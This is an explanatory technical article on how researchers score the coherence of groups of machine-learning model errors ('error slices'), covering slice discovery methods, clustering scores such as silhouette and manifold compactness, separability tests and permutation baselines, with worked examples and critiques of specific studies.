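# Measuring whether a model's errors share a common pattern

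## What an error group is and what it means for one to be coherent

An error group, usually called an error slice by researchers, is a set of inputs on which a machine-learning model does worse than it does overall. Its coherence is the degree to which its members belong together. Several research teams have tried to quantify coherence so that evaluators can tell a weakness with a pattern behind it from a collection of unrelated mistakes.

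The standard example comes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for forty attributes such as gender and hair colour. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier, a program that picks one answer from a fixed list, to label the hair in these photographs as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so the blond people in the training set were mostly women. A classifier can use that link and still score well, and this one labelled 94.8% of new photographs correctly. Hair colour and gender together define four groups, and accuracy on the worst of them was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which repeats the set-up, identifies the worst group as blond men.

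Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, trained the same kind of classifier and searched its errors without using the gender labels. Its accuracy was 76.4% on test photographs of blond people, but 33.8% on a group that the search returned. The faces the team sampled from this group were all men. They also examined an equally large set of the photographs on which the classifier was most wrong, and found it difficult to extract any common pattern. Although both sets are full of errors, only the group from the search shows an evaluator where the classifier is weak. The comparison set shows only that the classifier makes mistakes, which was already clear from its overall accuracy.

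### Loss, held-out data and distance

To find the worst mistakes, a program needs a measure of how wrong each prediction is, called the loss. A common version is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. This loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 2.3 when it is 0.1, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Loss therefore distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake, which a count of right and wrong answers cannot do. It can also be defined for tasks where a prediction can be partly right, such as finding pedestrians in a street scene.

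The search has to run on a held-out dataset, meaning labelled inputs that were not used in training. Sagawa and colleagues' classifier scored 99.9% on even the worst group of its training photographs, so an evaluator searching those would have found hardly any errors to sort.

Inputs can be sorted by similarity once a neural network has turned each one into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Yu and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers. The distance between two inputs is the distance between their embeddings, usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. An input's k nearest neighbours are the k other inputs closest to it. Clustering splits a dataset into groups whose members are closer to one another than to the rest. The embedding can come from the model under test, typically from the last layer before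 its answer, or from a separate network such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space.

### High error and coherence

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set out what a useful error group must satisfy: the model has a high error rate on it, and its members are coherent. Yu and colleagues write the error requirement as an inequality,

average loss in the group > average loss on all inputs + ε,

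where ε is a margin that the evaluator picks, and they add that the group should be as coherent as possible. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the group with everything outside it instead, and in their benchmark the margin is ten points of accuracy. For small groups the choice hardly matters. If a group makes up a share s of the data, its shortfall against overall accuracy is (1 − s) times its shortfall against the rest. With a group of 5% the two figures nearly coincide; with half the data, one is half the other.

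The error requirement alone rules out almost nothing. The CelebA classifier got 5.2% of the test photographs wrong. The set of all those photographs has an error rate of 100%, the highest possible, and so does any handful drawn from it. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to earlier evaluations that reported only the size or error rate of the groups. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) later used random samples of misclassified images as the naive baseline in a user study.

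Switching from errors to loss does not help, since the inputs with the highest loss always form the set with the highest average loss for its size. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examined such inputs for a classifier of perceived gender and found a mix of blurred, obscured, badly lit and out-of-frame faces. For a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, almost all the highest-loss reviews had the wrong label, such as text that called a CD a waste of money but came with a rating of four or five stars.

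A model's worst mistakes sometimes share a pattern. In a set of chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues could see two patterns among the high-loss images without any special search: a letter "R" at the side of the picture and very high contrast. Among the CelebA photographs labelled as not blond, Yu and colleagues found that the high-loss ones were recognisably of women who had brown hair, or who had blond hair and were mislabelled. The error rate does not show whether errors share patterns like these.

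A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches a labelled dataset for groups that meet both requirements. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives the usual recipe: embed the inputs, perhaps squeeze the embedding into fewer dimensions, cluster, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. Three methods keep coming back as points of comparison:

- Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, places one soft-edged ball in the model's own embedding, then moves and resizes it until the average loss inside is as high as possible. A minimum size, 2% of the data for images, stops it from shrinking onto a few bad points.
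- Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, fits a set of bell-shaped clouds to embeddings from a network trained on both images and text. It fits the true labels and the model's predictions at the same time, so that each cloud tends to hold one type of error.
- PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, flattens the model's own embedding to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence in the right class as a third. It clusters the result and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

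None of these methods computes a coherence score. As Yu and colleagues point out, coherence enters them only indirectly, through the clustering. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), groups found by clustering embeddings still often have poor coherence.

### Closeness, visible trait, cause

Part of the difficulty is that "coherent" has several meanings in this work, and a paper may begin with one and measure another.

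Most definitions of coherence are based on a trait that people can see. Johnson et al. define a coherent group as one "united by a single human-understandable concept", and Plumb et al. and Eyuboglu et al. use nearly the same words. Examples include "blond men" and "reviews in Spanish", which Spotlight found for the Amazon model.

Most coherence scores measure closeness in an embedding space. Yu and colleagues want groups that are easy to interpret, which depends on visible traits, but they compute manifold compactness, the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the group. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compute how closely the members align with the group's centre.

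The remaining sense of coherence is a shared cause. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) requires that the errors in a group be "wrong for the same reason", and compares errors by their links to the training data rather than by their appearance. Konforti and colleagues add a score for how often members of a group receive the same wrong answer, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause. If a classifier can only answer "blond" or "dark", it labels every blond person it gets wrong as dark, so any group of these errors gets a perfect score, even if the errors have different causes.

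The trait that a group of errors shares is easy to mistake for their cause, because the trait's name often sounds like an explanation. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common reasons why a model does badly on a group. The group may be rare in the training data. The right answer may be correlated with something irrelevant. For example, collapsed lungs are often treated with a chest drain, so a model may learn to look for the drain and miss collapsed lungs in patients without one. Or the labels may be unreliable for that group in particular, in which case the model may not be wrong at all. The trait "blond men" is compatible with all three reasons, so knowing it doesn't tell us which one applies.

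### What a closeness score takes for granted

An evaluator who offers a closeness score as evidence of a systematic weakness assumes that inputs that lie close together share a trait people can recognise. The evaluator also assumes that the model does worse on inputs with that trait in general, not only on those in the group, and that its failures on them have one cause.

Inputs with nearby embeddings tend to be alike in meaning. D'Eon and colleagues call this an emergent property of neural networks, and they do not know how far it depends on the architecture or training method. If a model tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background, they expect its embedding to mostly describe backgrounds, so a search there could not separate the birds. They also reported that they lacked the radiology knowledge to tell what, if anything, some of their groups of X-rays had in common. Plumb and colleagues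 give the best-known warning about inferring a weakness from a shared trait. If a model is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people, a method that looks for errors may return only the misclassified 10%, and someone inspecting that group could conclude that the model always gets such pictures wrong.

An invented case shows how each assumption can fail. A warehouse uses a classifier that catches 90% of damaged parcels from photographs. A slice discovery method returns twenty damaged parcels that the classifier missed, all close together in the embedding.

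The closeness may not be evidence of a shared pattern. If the embedding comes from a network trained on pictures of pets and holidays, it may give nearly the same numbers to every brown box on a grey belt. Any twenty parcels would then be close, including twenty that the classifier got right.

The parcels may instead share something that nobody can see. For example, they might all have passed under camera 4, whose software compresses images a little more. A reviewer who goes through the twenty pictures then can't describe what they have in common.

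Suppose the warehouse has photographs of 200 damaged parcels with red tape, and the classifier catches 180 of them, its usual 90%. If the search returns only the 20 misses, the reviewer sees red tape on every one and may wrongly report that the classifier fails on parcels with red tape.

The trait may instead be a real weak spot, but the errors that share it can still have different causes. Suppose the classifier catches only 60% of the plastic-wrapped parcels labelled as damaged. It misses some because glare hides the tear. Others are undamaged parcels that staff labelled as damaged because they mistook creases in the plastic for damage. More pictures of plastic-wrapped parcels might fix the glare problem but wouldn't correct the labels.

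A coherence score is least able to catch the red tape case. The twenty parcels are close together and share a trait that anyone can name, but a score based only on how close they are leaves out the necessary information about the 180 parcels outside the group. The right measure is what Johnson and colleagues call the performance gap, which is the model's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on all inputs that fit the description. The gap is zero for red tape and 30 points for plastic wrap.

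Errors can also share a cause without being close to one another. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 language models. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" in 81% of its replies. It was accurate when the right answer was "A" and did worse than random guessing when it was any other letter. Its errors therefore had a large common cause, even though the questions need not have shared a subject. When Ali moved the answer options to new letters, the main pattern across the models, apart from overall skill, followed the letter and barely followed the question. An embedding of the questions' content would scatter such errors, and a closeness score would probably rate them as incoherent.

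### Error consistency and other neighbours

All these senses of coherence concern one model's errors on many inputs, but a separate line of research compares the errors of two systems. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define error consistency as the extent to which two systems err on the same inputs, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. If this happens on 91% of inputs instead, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means the overlap expected by chance and 1 means perfect overlap. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks were highly consistent with one another, but that their consistency with people was little above chance.

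Error consistency doesn't measure whether the errors belong together. Two copies of the same classifier have an error consistency of 1, but the errors they share may still be unrelated to one another. More recent measures for language models have the same limitation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two models accept the same false claim, which matters when one model checks another.

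Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in an unrelated sense, to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated tries at the same task. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that this score rates a model as maximally incoherent if it answers every question correctly eight times out of nine, but gives only 0.125 to a model that repeats the same wrong answer eight times out of nine. The score measures how consistently a model answers the same question, not whether its failures on different questions form a group.

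### What hangs on the answer

If a model's failures form a systematic weakness, the evaluator should report it, and the report may change where the model is deployed. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients and so probably should not be used in a children's hospital. Johnson and colleagues imagine a self-driving-car company whose model seems to miss stop signs in snow. The company could delay the launch in snowy regions or collect more snowy footage. If the company is wrong about the snow, it wastes money, and retraining for snow may even make the model worse in other conditions.

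Targeted data can help a good deal when the diagnosis is right. Yu and colleagues added the validation set's photographs of blond men to the CelebA training data, along with the group their search had found among people without blond hair, and retrained the classifier three times. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 37.8% to 59.8% on average, compared with 42.4% when they added the same number of photographs at random. The team identified the blond men using CelebA's gender labels, so the experiment mainly shows how much it helps to name the right trait, and is a much weaker test of whether a closeness score finds that trait.

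The remaining option is to treat the errors as noise. Konforti and colleagues accept that some of the groups a search returns reflect noisy failures, and they use their coherence scores to rank these groups lower. The larger the search, the more such a filter is needed. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a group that an automatic search found on a language-model benchmark, defined by a context that is not long, high overlap between question and context, and a low density of entity phrases. Its error rate is 93%, but the paper presents it as a candidate, not a confirmed finding. Mistaking noise for a weakness can also harm training. The mislabelled Amazon reviews have the highest loss in their dataset, and d'Eon and colleagues warn that training methods which concentrate on high-loss examples could push a model to memorise these reviews along with their wrong labels.

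## Measures of spread and separation

The simplest coherence scores come from cluster analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with clustering. They measure only closeness.

### Spread around a centre

Suppose a group has n members with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, and c is their average, the centre of the group. Variance is the average squared distance from the centre:

variance = (1/n) × Σ ‖xᵢ − c‖²

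A low variance means a tight group, but because variance squares distances, one stray member can dominate the result. Mean absolute deviation uses absolute differences instead. For each number in the embedding, it averages the members' absolute differences from the mean, then adds up those averages. Median absolute deviation uses medians in place of the mean and the average, so a few strays hardly change it.

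Suppose each error's embedding is a single number, and three errors are at 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1 and 9, so the variance is 14/3, or about 4.67. The mean absolute deviation is (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2. The median is 2, and the absolute differences from it are 1, 0 and 4, so the median absolute deviation is 1. Without the error at 6, the variance would be only 0.25.

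These scores depend on the embedding's scale. If every embedding were ten times as long, the variance would be a hundred times as large without any change in the errors. The scores also don't account for anything outside the group, so any twenty of the warehouse's look-alike brown boxes would have a low variance. Variance can mislead even on a single dataset. Yu and colleagues found that, unlike manifold compactness, it sometimes rose when they narrowed a labelled group to a more specific one.

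### Silhouette and the Davies-Bouldin index

To bring in the surroundings, Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, compared each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster. Let b be its average distance to the members of whichever other cluster gives the smallest average. The point's silhouette is

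s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A point's silhouette score is close to 1 if the point is deep inside its own cluster, about 0 if it is on the border, and negative if it is nearer to another cluster. The score of a group, or of a whole clustering, is the average over its points.

Add a second cluster to the example, with errors at 10 and 12. The three original errors then score as follows:

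| Error at | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.10 |

The first cluster's average silhouette is 0.51. If the second cluster moves to 7 and 9, the first cluster's variance is still 4.67, but its average silhouette drops to 0.20. The error at 6 now scores −0.56 because it is closer to the second cluster than to its own.

The Davies-Bouldin index, from 1979, also compares spread with separation, but uses only the clusters' centres and their spreads, meaning the average distance of a cluster's points from its centre. For each pair of clusters, it adds the two spreads and divides the sum by the distance between the centres. The index is the average of each cluster's highest ratio. Lower values are better, and there is no upper limit. In the example, the spreads are 2 and 1 and the centres are 8 apart, so the index is 3/8, or 0.375.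 After the move, the centres are 5 apart and the index is 0.6.

Both scores are unitless, unlike variance, but they are still hard to compare because they depend on how the evaluator divided up the rest of the data. The "nearest other cluster" might be another group of errors or a group of correctly handled inputs, and the same errors can score well against one and badly against the other. Both scores also favour compact, rounded clusters. If a model fails on street scenes from dusk to full night, the errors may form a long band in the embedding. The two ends are far apart, so the silhouette is low even though every scene in the band resembles the next.

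### Separating errors from successes

An evaluator can also ask how well the errors stand apart from the inputs the model got right. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, turned this into a score. They take one class at a time, such as all photographs labelled "old", from a held-out dataset. They embed the photographs with CLIP and train a second, very simple classifier to predict whether the original model was right. This second classifier is a linear support vector machine, which divides the space with a flat boundary and tries to leave as wide a margin as it can on both sides. For an embedding x it computes

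h(x) = w · x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. A positive result predicts a success and a negative one an error. The weights define a direction in the embedding space that runs from hard inputs to easy ones.

The strength of the pattern is the classifier's accuracy on data it was not trained on. To measure it, Jain and colleagues split the data in half, train on one half, test on the other, and then swap the halves. Because errors are usually rare, Jain and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on errors and its accuracy on successes. If a model is 90% accurate, a classifier that always predicts success has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

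This score works in the red tape case, where closeness scores fail. Suppose the warehouse photographs 2,000 damaged parcels and the classifier misses 200 of them. Of the 200 parcels with red tape, it misses 20. A rule that predicts an error wherever there is red tape flags 10% of the errors and leaves 90% of the successes unflagged. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, so red tape gives no information about where the model fails. Now suppose 200 parcels are wrapped in plastic and the classifier misses 80 of them. The corresponding rule flags 40% of the errors and leaves 93% of the successes unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 67%.

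Jain and colleagues tested the score on a pattern they had planted. They trained models to tell old faces from young ones on versions of CelebA in which old men outnumbered old women, and young women outnumbered young men, by a factor of one to eight. The score closely tracked the imbalance. At a factor of four, the model correctly classified 90% of the old men but only 54% of the old women. Old women and young men made up a third of the photographs but 89% of those the second classifier flagged as likely errors.

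The result was less clear on chest X-rays, where nobody had planted a pattern. Of the images labelled as free of fluid around the lungs, the model misclassified 12.6% and the second classifier flagged 28.1%. Sixty per cent of the flagged images were taken from front to back, compared with 38% of the whole class. The usual back-to-front view requires a patient well enough to stand, so the direction is related to how ill the patient is. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model might rely on the direction, but the score doesn't establish whether it does.

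A flat boundary can also miss a real pattern. If a model fails on very dark and very bright pictures, the errors lie on both sides of the successes and no flat boundary separates them, so the score could stay near 50%. The team acknowledges that the method finds only the most prominent failure in each class. A high score also doesn't mean that the errors are close together, since two distant clusters of errors can lie on the same side of the boundary. The method worked less well in the model's own embedding. The team argues that the model may have memorised its few training photographs of older women and placed them far from new ones in that embedding.

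Later researchers on image models have mostly treated the method as something to improve on. *HiBug2* (2025) lists it with Domino and Spotlight among methods that, according to several studies, often fail to produce coherent groups. Konforti and colleagues object to the method's reliance on CLIP because CLIP is a separate network and may describe the errors in terms unrelated to how the tested model reached its answers.

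The same idea is more widely used in research on language models, where it grew out of an older technique called linear probing. *No Answer Needed* (2025) records a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, before it answers. The paper subtracts the average activations for questions the model goes on to get wrong from the average for those it gets right, and uses the resulting direction to predict success on new questions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computes a direction from only fifty labelled examples. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the direction ranks the right one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

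A direction like this may only track how hard a question is for the model, in which case the errors on its far side need have nothing else in common. The direction also need not cause the errors. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses a direction in a model's activations to predict whether its final answer will be correct, but cautions that the same direction may not be the best one for changing the answer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites a study in which such directions detected signs of made-up answers but failed to correct them.

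### Why a score needs a chance value

Errors that form no groups can still score as "reasonable" on a common rule of thumb, which calls an average silhouette above 0.25 weak, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.7 strong. For example, six errors at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are evenly spaced, so there is no natural place to divide them. Splitting them in the middle still gives an average silhouette of 0.51, the same as for the first group in the earlier example. Clustering algorithms look for splits like this, and they find them even in data that contain no groups.

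The rule can also be too strict. In embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, the distances between points tend to become more alike, which lowers silhouettes even when the groups are real. A score should therefore be compared with its chance value, the score that a random group of the same size gets on the same measure. For variance, the whole dataset provides a good estimate, because a random group has nearly the same variance on average. In Yu and colleagues' embedding, the variance is 42.9 for all CelebA photographs and 36.2 for those of blond people, so the blond group's variance is only about 16% lower than a random group's.

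For more complicated scores, evaluators can use a permutation test. They shuffle the data to destroy the pattern but leave the rest alone, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. If hardly any shuffled score is as high as the real one, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the kind the shuffle imitates. To test separability, for instance, an evaluator would reassign the labels "right" and "wrong" at random and retrain the second classifier each time. This is useful even though guessing gives 50%, because Jain and colleagues try several settings of their classifier and report the best result, which can lift the score a little above 50% when there is no pattern.

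### FailureScope

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test tasks for language models by which models fail them. From 2,664 tasks in six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, it keeps the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models failed. Each task gets a behaviour vector, which records whether each of 18 models passed or failed, and a vector that encodes its text. Saban joins the two, with a weight of α on the text and 1 − α on the behaviour, and runs a clustering algorithm that can leave outliers unassigned. At the chosen setting, α = 0.1, the algorithm finds 25 clusters with an average silhouette of 0.119.

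By the rule of thumb, this falls below even the weak range, so Saban ran a permutation test. Saban repeated the clustering for the test and got 23 clusters with a silhouette of 0.140. Saban then shuffled each model's column of passes and fails across the tasks, independently of the other columns. This preserved each model's overall pass rate but removed any tendency of models to fail the same tasks. The text vectors and cluster labels did not change. Over 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette averaged −0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.011, and none reached 0.140.

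The average is below zero because silhouette compares a task's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest of the 22 others. After the shuffle, a task is about as far from its own cluster as from any other, so the nearest of the 22 is usually a little closer by chance.

The test convincingly rules out the explanation that each model fails at its own rate regardless of what the others do. It does not rule out other explanations, such as some tasks being harder than others, because shuffling the columns removes differences in difficulty along with everything else. All four leading models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks. A history question and a programming task can therefore share a cluster because they are about equally hard, without sharing a type of failure. Saban reports that 87% of the clusters mix tasks from different benchmarks and takes this as a sign of shared failure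 patterns, but equal difficulty would also produce such mixing.

Missing data could also have produced the score. Fifty-five percent of the pass/fail entries were missing, mainly because twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Tasks from those three benchmarks therefore have the same twelve filled-in values, which brings them closer together regardless of how those models would have performed. The shuffle scatters these values too, so it can't separate their effect from that of real shared failures.

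The test also does not show whether the algorithm would have found equally good clusters in shuffled data. Saban kept the cluster labels fixed and did not recluster after each shuffle, reasoning that this would use most of the computing budget without changing the conclusion. But the labels had been fitted to the real data, so they would inevitably fit the shuffled data less well. Even evenly spaced errors, split in the middle into two clusters, would pass such a test if there were more than a handful of them. An evaluator has to recluster every shuffled dataset to rule out clusters created by the algorithm.

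The score also depends heavily on the mix of text and behaviour:

| Weight on text (α) | Silhouette | Clusters | Tasks left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (behaviour only) | 0.21 | 16 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 0.119 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 12 | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 8 | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 0.09 | 15 | 45.2% |

Saban reports choosing α by silhouette, but three of the other settings score higher while leaving a fifth or more of the tasks unassigned. If the score covers only assigned tasks, as is usual, an algorithm can raise it by leaving out tasks that fit poorly. A setting with a lower silhouette may well be best for diagnosis, since an evaluator wants to assign as many failures as possible to clusters.

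How the gaps are filled matters even more. With the same tasks and α, filling every gap with zero gives 10 clusters and a silhouette of 0.774. Using the task's average instead gives a silhouette of 0.775, while using the model's average gives 0.119.

Saban applied the same method to 363 longer conversations with five models and got a silhouette of 0.92, but warns against comparing this with the 0.12 for single tasks. The two datasets differ in the number of clusters, the length of the vectors and the share of missing entries. The conversation study used no text vectors, only five pass-or-fail results per conversation. These allow only 32 different patterns, so many conversations have identical vectors. In the largest cluster, all five models failed all 162 conversations, so the distances within it are zero and each member has a silhouette of exactly 1. The same is true of a cluster of 42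 conversations that every model passed. These two clusters contain about three quarters of the conversations that the algorithm assigned to a cluster, so most of the 0.92 is due to the coarseness of the data.

Other evidence is needed to show that the task clusters are meaningful. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, Saban had one language model name the clusters and another check whether sampled tasks fitted the names. The second model accepted 93% of the tasks in the arithmetic clusters but only 55% overall. No people took part in the naming or checking.

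The clusters did better in a test of their usefulness. Saban rebuilt them without one model, then tried to rank that model's weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. With 50 tasks spread over the clusters, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for a sample spread over the benchmarks and 0.34 for a random sample. With 100 tasks, the sample spread over the benchmarks did slightly better. The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the true ranking is itself a ranking of clusters.

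### Silhouette as proof of failure types

Other researchers have offered silhouettes as evidence of meaningful failure types without giving the value expected by chance. In *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) present CE-Graph, a program that repairs workflows, which are chains of language-model calls and other steps that together solve a problem. CE-Graph collects a workflow's failures and has a language model reduce each one to the step where it happened and a short error message. It then clusters the results and edits the workflow to fix the largest cluster. The researchers argue that failures form recurring, meaningful patterns, and support this with a silhouette of 0.42 and a Davies-Bouldin index of 0.78. For AFlow, a rival system, the figures are 0.11 and 2.35.

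The figures compare the failures of two different systems, so they don't show one workflow's failures becoming more coherent as it improves. Part of the difference could also come from the embedding, which gives each step its own coordinate and so puts failures at different steps at least 1.4 units apart, however similar their messages. A system that fails at only a few steps could therefore produce neat clusters whatever goes wrong there. A language model writes the messages, and if it describes two failures with the same stock phrase, they end up close together even if their causes differ.

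The figures are also hard to check. The table the paper cites for them instead shows the results of moving workflows from one dataset to another, and a note there describes CE-Graph's results as "target projections" still to be replaced with real data. Names such as "API misuse" and "calculation errors" appear on a plot of the clusters, but the paper reports no test of whether people would sort the failures that way, and its ethics statement rules out any research with human subjects.

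Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the grouping is useful. When they removed the clustering step, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 55.9% to 51.3%. If that result holds, the clusters help the program choose what to repair, and they could do so even if a person saw no common type of failure in them.

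## Counting shared neighbours: manifold compactness

Variance and silhouettes rely on straight-line distances in the embedding space. Yu and colleagues count shared neighbours instead, because real data fill only a tiny part of that space. Suppose a camera photographs a parcel while it turns once on a turntable. Each photograph's embedding has 512 numbers, but the parcel's angle determines them all, so the embeddings lie along a closed loop. Mathematicians call such a loop, or a smooth surface of more dimensions, a manifold. The straight line from the front view to a side view cuts across the inside of the loop, where there are no photographs. A path along the loop passes only through views that the camera could take. Yu and colleagues argue that the length of this path, called the geodesic distance, reflects dissimilarity better.

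As evidence, the team drew two-dimensional maps of the blond CelebA photographs. On a map that mainly preserves straight-line distances, the photographs don't separate into clusters. They do on maps from t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that try to keep neighbours together, and the classifier's accuracy is about 82% in one cluster, 69% in another and 28% in a third. The clusters alone are weak evidence, because t-SNE and UMAP tend to exaggerate gaps. The accuracies are more persuasive, because both maps show a cluster where the classifier is usually wrong even though neither method uses its errors.

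Nobody has a formula for the surface on which faces or street scenes lie, so Yu and colleagues approximate it with a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each input to its k nearest neighbours. Over short distances a straight line stays close to the surface, so the nearest neighbours are usually right even where longer straight-line distances are misleading. The approximation fails where two parts of the surface pass close to each other and a link connects them across the gap. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2025), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier Ricci Curvature*, call these links shortcuts. Their program removes suspicious links and checks whether the two ends of each are still close by other routes. If they are not, the link was probably a shortcut. Manifold compactness counts every link without checking for shortcuts.

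Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i, and 0 otherwise. For a group S with |S| members,

manifold compactness = (1/|S|) × Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S.

Manifold compactness is the number of links inside the group divided by the group's size. Yu and colleagues set k to 10. They embed images with CLIP and text with BERT, a network trained on written language.

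The errors in the silhouette example are at 1, 2, 6, 10 and 12. With k = 2, the group at 1, 2 and 6 has six outgoing links. Five stay inside the group and one runs from 6 to 10, so the compactness is 5/3, or 1.67. If the errors at 10 and 12 move to 7 and 9, both links from 6 leave the group and its compactness drops to 4/3, or 1.33.

Manifold compactness is motivated by geodesic distance, but its formula counts only direct links, so long, thin groups can score high. For the model that fails on street scenes from dusk to full night, suppose that 50 such scenes lie evenly spaced along a line that continues into daylight. A scene in the middle has five neighbours on each side, all in the group. Only the five scenes nearest to daylight have neighbours outside the group, with 15 such links in total. The compactness is (500 − 15)/50 = 9.7 out of 10, although the two ends of the group are far apart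 and its variance is high.

### Range and chance value

Yu and colleagues describe the score as an average number of links but don't state its range or chance value, both of which follow from the definition. Each member has k outgoing links, so the score runs from 0, when no member is a neighbour of another, to k, when every member's nearest neighbours are all in the group. A group with k or fewer members can't reach k, because each member has fewer than k others to link to. The search for errors on blond people returned a group with a score of 8.09, so on average about eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours were also in the group.

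The chance value comes from a short calculation. If an evaluator draws the group at random from n inputs, each link of a member lands on one of the |S| − 1 other members with probability (|S| − 1)/(n − 1). A member has k links, so the expected score is

k × (|S| − 1)/(n − 1).

For a group of 50 among 1,000 inputs and k = 10, this is 490/999, or about 0.49. The formula agrees with a published figure. Yu and colleagues drew random samples of 150 photographs from CelebA for a test on nested groups. The samples scored 0.07 on average, and the formula gives 0.075 for their validation set of 19,867 photographs.

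The chance value is roughly k times the group's share of the data, so scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. The blond group contains 5% of the photographs in its search and scored 8.09, against a chance value of about 0.5. The group of people without blond hair scored 5.54, but it contains 1% of the photographs in its search, so its chance value is about 0.1. The team gives every method's group the same size so that the methods can be compared fairly.

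Unlike variance, the score does not change if every embedding becomes ten times as long, since the neighbours stay the same. Unlike a silhouette, it also doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides up the other inputs. But every input has ten nearest neighbours, however remote they are. Twenty-five inputs spread far apart, with no other inputs nearby, would get the maximum score of 10, just like twenty-five nearly identical ones, so "compactness" is a slightly misleading name.

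Network researchers have used nearly the same measure for years to look for communities, such as circles of friends. Yang and Leskovec (2012), in *Defining and Evaluating Network Communities based on Ground-truth*, call it "average degree", one of thirteen scores they tested on 230 social, collaboration and product networks with known groups. Two other scores matched the known groups best. They were conductance, which is the share of a group's links that lead outside it, and the share of members who belong to a triangle (three members all linked to each other).

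The success of conductance is mildly encouraging for manifold compactness, because compactness is a version of conductance that omits the links coming in from inputs outside the group. Every input in a nearest-neighbour graph has exactly k outgoing links, so a compactness of 8.09 means that 81% of the members' outgoing links stay inside the group and 19% leave it.

Counting triangles might also help. Friggeri, Chelius and Fleury (2011), in *Triangles to Capture Social Cohesion*, built a score that rises with the number of triangles inside a group and falls with the number that have one corner outside it. People rated computer-generated groups of their own Facebook friends from one to four stars, and the score was a strong indicator of their ratings. In a nearest-neighbour graph, a shortcut would rarely be part of a triangle, since its two ends have few neighbours in common. But people choose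 their Facebook friends, while links in an embedding come from distances, so the result may not carry over.

### Hard cases

A high score shows that each member of a group resembles some of the others, but not that all of them belong together. Suppose a group of 50 errors consists of two unrelated clumps of 25, such as photographs with glare and photographs taken upside down. If each clump is tight, every photograph's ten nearest neighbours come from its own clump, and the group scores 10, the same as a single clump of 50. Five unrelated clumps of eleven would also score 10, because eleven inputs are enough to give each member ten neighbours.

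If the clumps were far apart, the group's high variance would reveal the problem. The closeness score of Konforti and colleagues, which is the average cosine similarity between the members and the group's centre, would also fall. The score is 1 when all the members point in the same direction from the origin, and about 0.71 for two equal clumps at right angles, where the centre lies halfway between them. Both alternatives would also give a worse score to the band of street scenes, where the spread is harmless.

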